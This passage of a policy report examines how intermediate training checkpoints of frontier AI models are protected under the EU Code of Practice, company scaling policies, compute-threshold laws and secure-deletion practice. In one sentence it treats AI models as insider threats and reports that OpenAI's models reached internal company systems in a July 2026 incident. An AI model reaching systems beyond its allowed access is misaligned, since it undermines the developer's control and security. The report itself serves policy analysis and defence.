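| Staging | Increase security as the model's abilities grow | The copy may have weaker protection than the final model |
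| Exemption | None of the security rules if a downloadable model is more capable | The copy may need no protection under the Code |

The register is probably the most useful of these rules for checkpoints, because developers can't guard or delete copies they have forgotten. Samwald and colleagues also call for alerts when someone copies weights to an unmanaged device, and for reviews, at least every six months, of who may access the weights. They count AI models among possible insider threats. This concern is no longer theoretical, because OpenAI's own models reached the company's internal systems during the July 2026 incident.

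It's less clear whether developers must keep protecting checkpoints after they publish the final weights. The duty lasts until the model's "parameters" are public, but in the Code, "model" refers to different versions depending on the context. A sensible reading is that publishing one version doesn't end the duty to protect another. Otherwise, a developer could remove dangerous knowledge from its final model, publish that model, and stop guarding an earlier copy that still has the knowledge.

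#### Tests during training

Developers may choose when to run the lighter tests, based for example on time, training compute or stage of development. They must describe and justify the choice in their safety framework. The tests can be automated and needn't meet the Code's full standard for evaluations. A worrying result should lead to a deeper assessment, but a complete assessment is normally required only before the model goes on the market.

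Automatic tests may underestimate what a partially trained checkpoint can do, because base models score poorly without examples in the prompt and some abilities appear only after fine-tuning. A developer could reduce this problem by briefly fine-tuning the checkpoint before testing it. Good times to test would be just before annealing and when the model first follows instructions reliably, since its usefulness to a thief changes most around those stages.

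#### Staging

Raising security as capability grows makes sense for a system in use, but a thief can keep training a stolen checkpoint. A developer that bases security on what the checkpoint can do today will therefore underestimate what it could become. The Code partly addresses this by telling developers to consider the "current and expected capabilities" of their models when deciding which attackers to defend against. A checkpoint's expected capabilities are a good reason to have the final model's security in place before the training run begins.

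The minimum group of attackers includes outside criminals, whom Samwald and colleagues define as about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. These attackers closely match those in RAND's third level. But the Code doesn't set one level for every developer, and a developer may replace the listed measures with others that achieve the same aims.

#### The exemption for weaker models

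A model is exempt from the security rules if its capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download. The glossary specifies that these comparisons use a single version of each model, so a developer could compare a partially trained checkpoint with the best open-weight model without considering the final version.

The copy would often score lower than downloadable models on ordinary tests. For example, a base model that has had no reinforcement learning looks far inferior to a downloadable reasoning model, even though a thief could close much of the gap cheaply, as DeepSeek's work on R1-Zero suggests. The comparison would be fairer if the developer fine-tuned the copy first, but the exemption doesn't specify how to measure capability. It is also unclear whether a model counts as inferior if it is weaker overall but stronger in biology.

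In practice, a large developer is unlikely to remove protection from one copy stored with more capable ones. Under the Code, readers should also interpret its rules according to their purpose of reducing serious risk. The exemption is more likely to matter at a smaller company with a single training run, or for old checkpoints that the best open-weight models have overtaken. Relaxing protection for many of these old checkpoints would be reasonable, because they would add little to what people can already download.

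It is also unclear whether the AI Act covers models that never go on sale, because it excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market. Samwald and colleagues nevertheless include development before release in the lifecycle that signatories agree to manage. Signatories may therefore have promised more for their checkpoints than the Act requires of a company that trains a model only for internal use.

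### What company policies cover

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) refers to theft of "model weights" and never mentions training checkpoints. "Model weights" is broad enough to include them, but the policy sets no security level for a model that is still in training. It recommends security roughly equivalent to RAND's SL4 for the whole industry once AI could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic doesn't promise to reach that level alone, but it commits to keeping protections at least as strong as ASL-3, its current standard.

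In May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state from the attackers that ASL-3 security was meant to stop. It reasoned that only a small number of employees might be able to steal a model, so they added little to the risk. That argument is weaker for checkpoints if more people handle them. Anthropic now plans to keep central records of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for threats, including suspicious behaviour by staff.

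Anthropic's policy doesn't require tests at fixed points during training. Every three to six months, the company publishes a report on the risks of its public models. The report also covers a model used internally if its risks from misaligned behaviour or automated research could be much greater than those of earlier models. A checkpoint in storage doesn't qualify, because it isn't in use and the risk that a thief could use it to make a weapon isn't one of those two risks.

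Anthropic's earlier policies dealt more directly with models in training. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes a commitment not to "train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Under that version, Anthropic would monitor a model during pretraining and pause training if the model became as capable as another that needed better security than the company had. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes a similar promise to pause in the original policy. Anthropic replaced this approach when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, because it thought that if it paused alone, less careful developers might end up in the lead.

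OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) is more explicit about development. A model with "High" capability needs strong security, and it must have safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability also needs safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) focuses on model weight theft and recommends RAND security levels for different dangerous abilities.

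| Developer | Wording about unreleased models | Tests during training | Interval in an earlier policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | "Model weights" | No fixed points | Every fourfold increase in effective compute |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | Models in development, at the Critical level | No fixed interval | Every twofold increase |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | "Model weights" | Regular tests, no fixed compute interval | Every sixfold increase |

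Effective compute is the computing used in training, adjusted for improvements in training methods. Within one run, it grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens processed. If a developer tests at fourfold intervals of effective compute and the last test is on the finished base model, the previous test would fall a quarter of the way through pretraining. About 67 copies would fall between those two tests if the developer kept 90 evenly spaced ones. The number would be 45 for a twofold interval and 75 for a sixfold one.

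The old rules were also hard to follow well. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities. It had also planned a safety buffer that would let a model grow sixfold before becoming dangerous, but found that it couldn't confidently predict the buffer with its methods. Anthropic then extended the maximum time between tests from three months to six, because frequent testing had left teams too little time to improve the tests.

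Outsiders can at least check a company's testing against a fixed schedule. All three companies have signed the EU Code, so each should have chosen points during training for lighter tests. Those choices may appear only in the full frameworks that the companies give to the EU's AI Office, since the Code lets them publish summaries instead.

### Do compute thresholds miss checkpoints?

Several laws use the number of calculations in a training run to decide which models to cover. For a standard language model, pretraining takes approximately

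operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

Trinity Large has 400 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion of them for each of its 17 trillion training tokens, so its training took about 1.3 × 10^24 operations. That is well below every threshold discussed here.

A threshold could apply to the computing already used to train a checkpoint or to the computing planned for the final model. The table shows how much of a training run would fall below the threshold if only past computing counted.

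| Planned total for the final model | Share of the run below 10^25 | Share of the run below 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^25 operations | 33% | All of it |
| 1.2 × 10^26 | 8% | 83% |
| 2 × 10^26 | 5% | 50% |
| 5 × 10^26 | 2% | 20% |

A model's abilities do not change in any special way at these points in training. A rule that protected only checkpoints from the second half of a training run would not cover earlier ones that a capable thief could finish training or fine-tune.

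The EU's threshold mostly avoids this problem. The AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or of learning that the model will reach it. Since developers reserve their chips in advance, they usually know before training starts whether a model will reach it. A signatory of the Code has up to four weeks after the notification to confirm its safety framework. That could be late for a newcomer with a short training run. Arcee AI, for example, pretrained Trinity Large in 33 days.

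California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets a threshold of 10^26 operations for training a model, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It covers developers that have started training a model and intend to use that much computing, so their duties can begin while every existing checkpoint is still below the threshold. Covered developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish how they protect "unreleased model weights", which can include checkpoints, but the law lets them choose the level of security.

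SB 53 is less helpful after a theft, because stolen weights count as a critical safety incident only if the theft results in death or injury. Under the EU Code, once a developer learns that its model was involved in a serious breach in which someone took or accessed the weights, it has five days to report the breach. Early notice could matter a great deal, because a thief might spend months training a checkpoint before using it.

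New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It uses the same figure of 10^26 operations, and lawmakers amended it to follow California's law closely. It probably treats unfinished models in much the same way, though nobody has yet had to apply it to one.

A US export rule from January 2025 would have required a licence to send the weights of certain closed models abroad if their training had taken at least 10^26 operations. The rule applied to the weights themselves, so a checkpoint saved before training reached that threshold seems to have fallen outside it, even if the developer planned to train the model much further. The rule also exempted closed models weaker than the best open-weight one. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule.

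Even a threshold based on planned computing can miss some checkpoints. A developer may plan a run below the threshold and then extend it, leaving earlier copies that nobody treated as sensitive. Better training methods can also produce a very capable model without crossing the threshold, which then covers neither the model nor its checkpoints. If a checkpoint is stolen, the thief may finish training it in a country where none of these laws apply.

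### Secure deletion

A checkpoint that no longer exists can't leak, but destroying every copy takes care. Ordinary deletion may only mark the storage space as free, and cloud services often keep older versions and backups. If all the copies are encrypted with one key, the developer can make them unreadable at once by destroying the key, a method called cryptographic erasure. This fails if anyone has kept an unencrypted copy or a second copy of the key, which is another reason to have a complete register. The EU Code ends the duty to protect weights once the developer has "securely deleted" them, but doesn't define the term.

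Developers need some older checkpoints during training in case they have to roll back. In the K2-Horizon run, keeping the latest 20 or so would have been enough for every rollback. The rest were useful mainly for evaluation and research. A developer of a closed model could keep far fewer, but its own safety researchers would find it harder to tell when a dangerous ability appeared.

Companies also have reasons to keep finished models. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it releases, and of models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. The promise doesn't cover ordinary intermediate checkpoints. The EU Code's duty to protect unpublished weights has no end date for the models Anthropic promised to preserve.

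Developers may have to keep the copies that would be most useful to a thief. While a model is on the market, the EU Code generally requires its developer to give some outside evaluators access to the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only version if one exists. The developer can provide this access through its own servers without sharing the weights, but it still has to store them.
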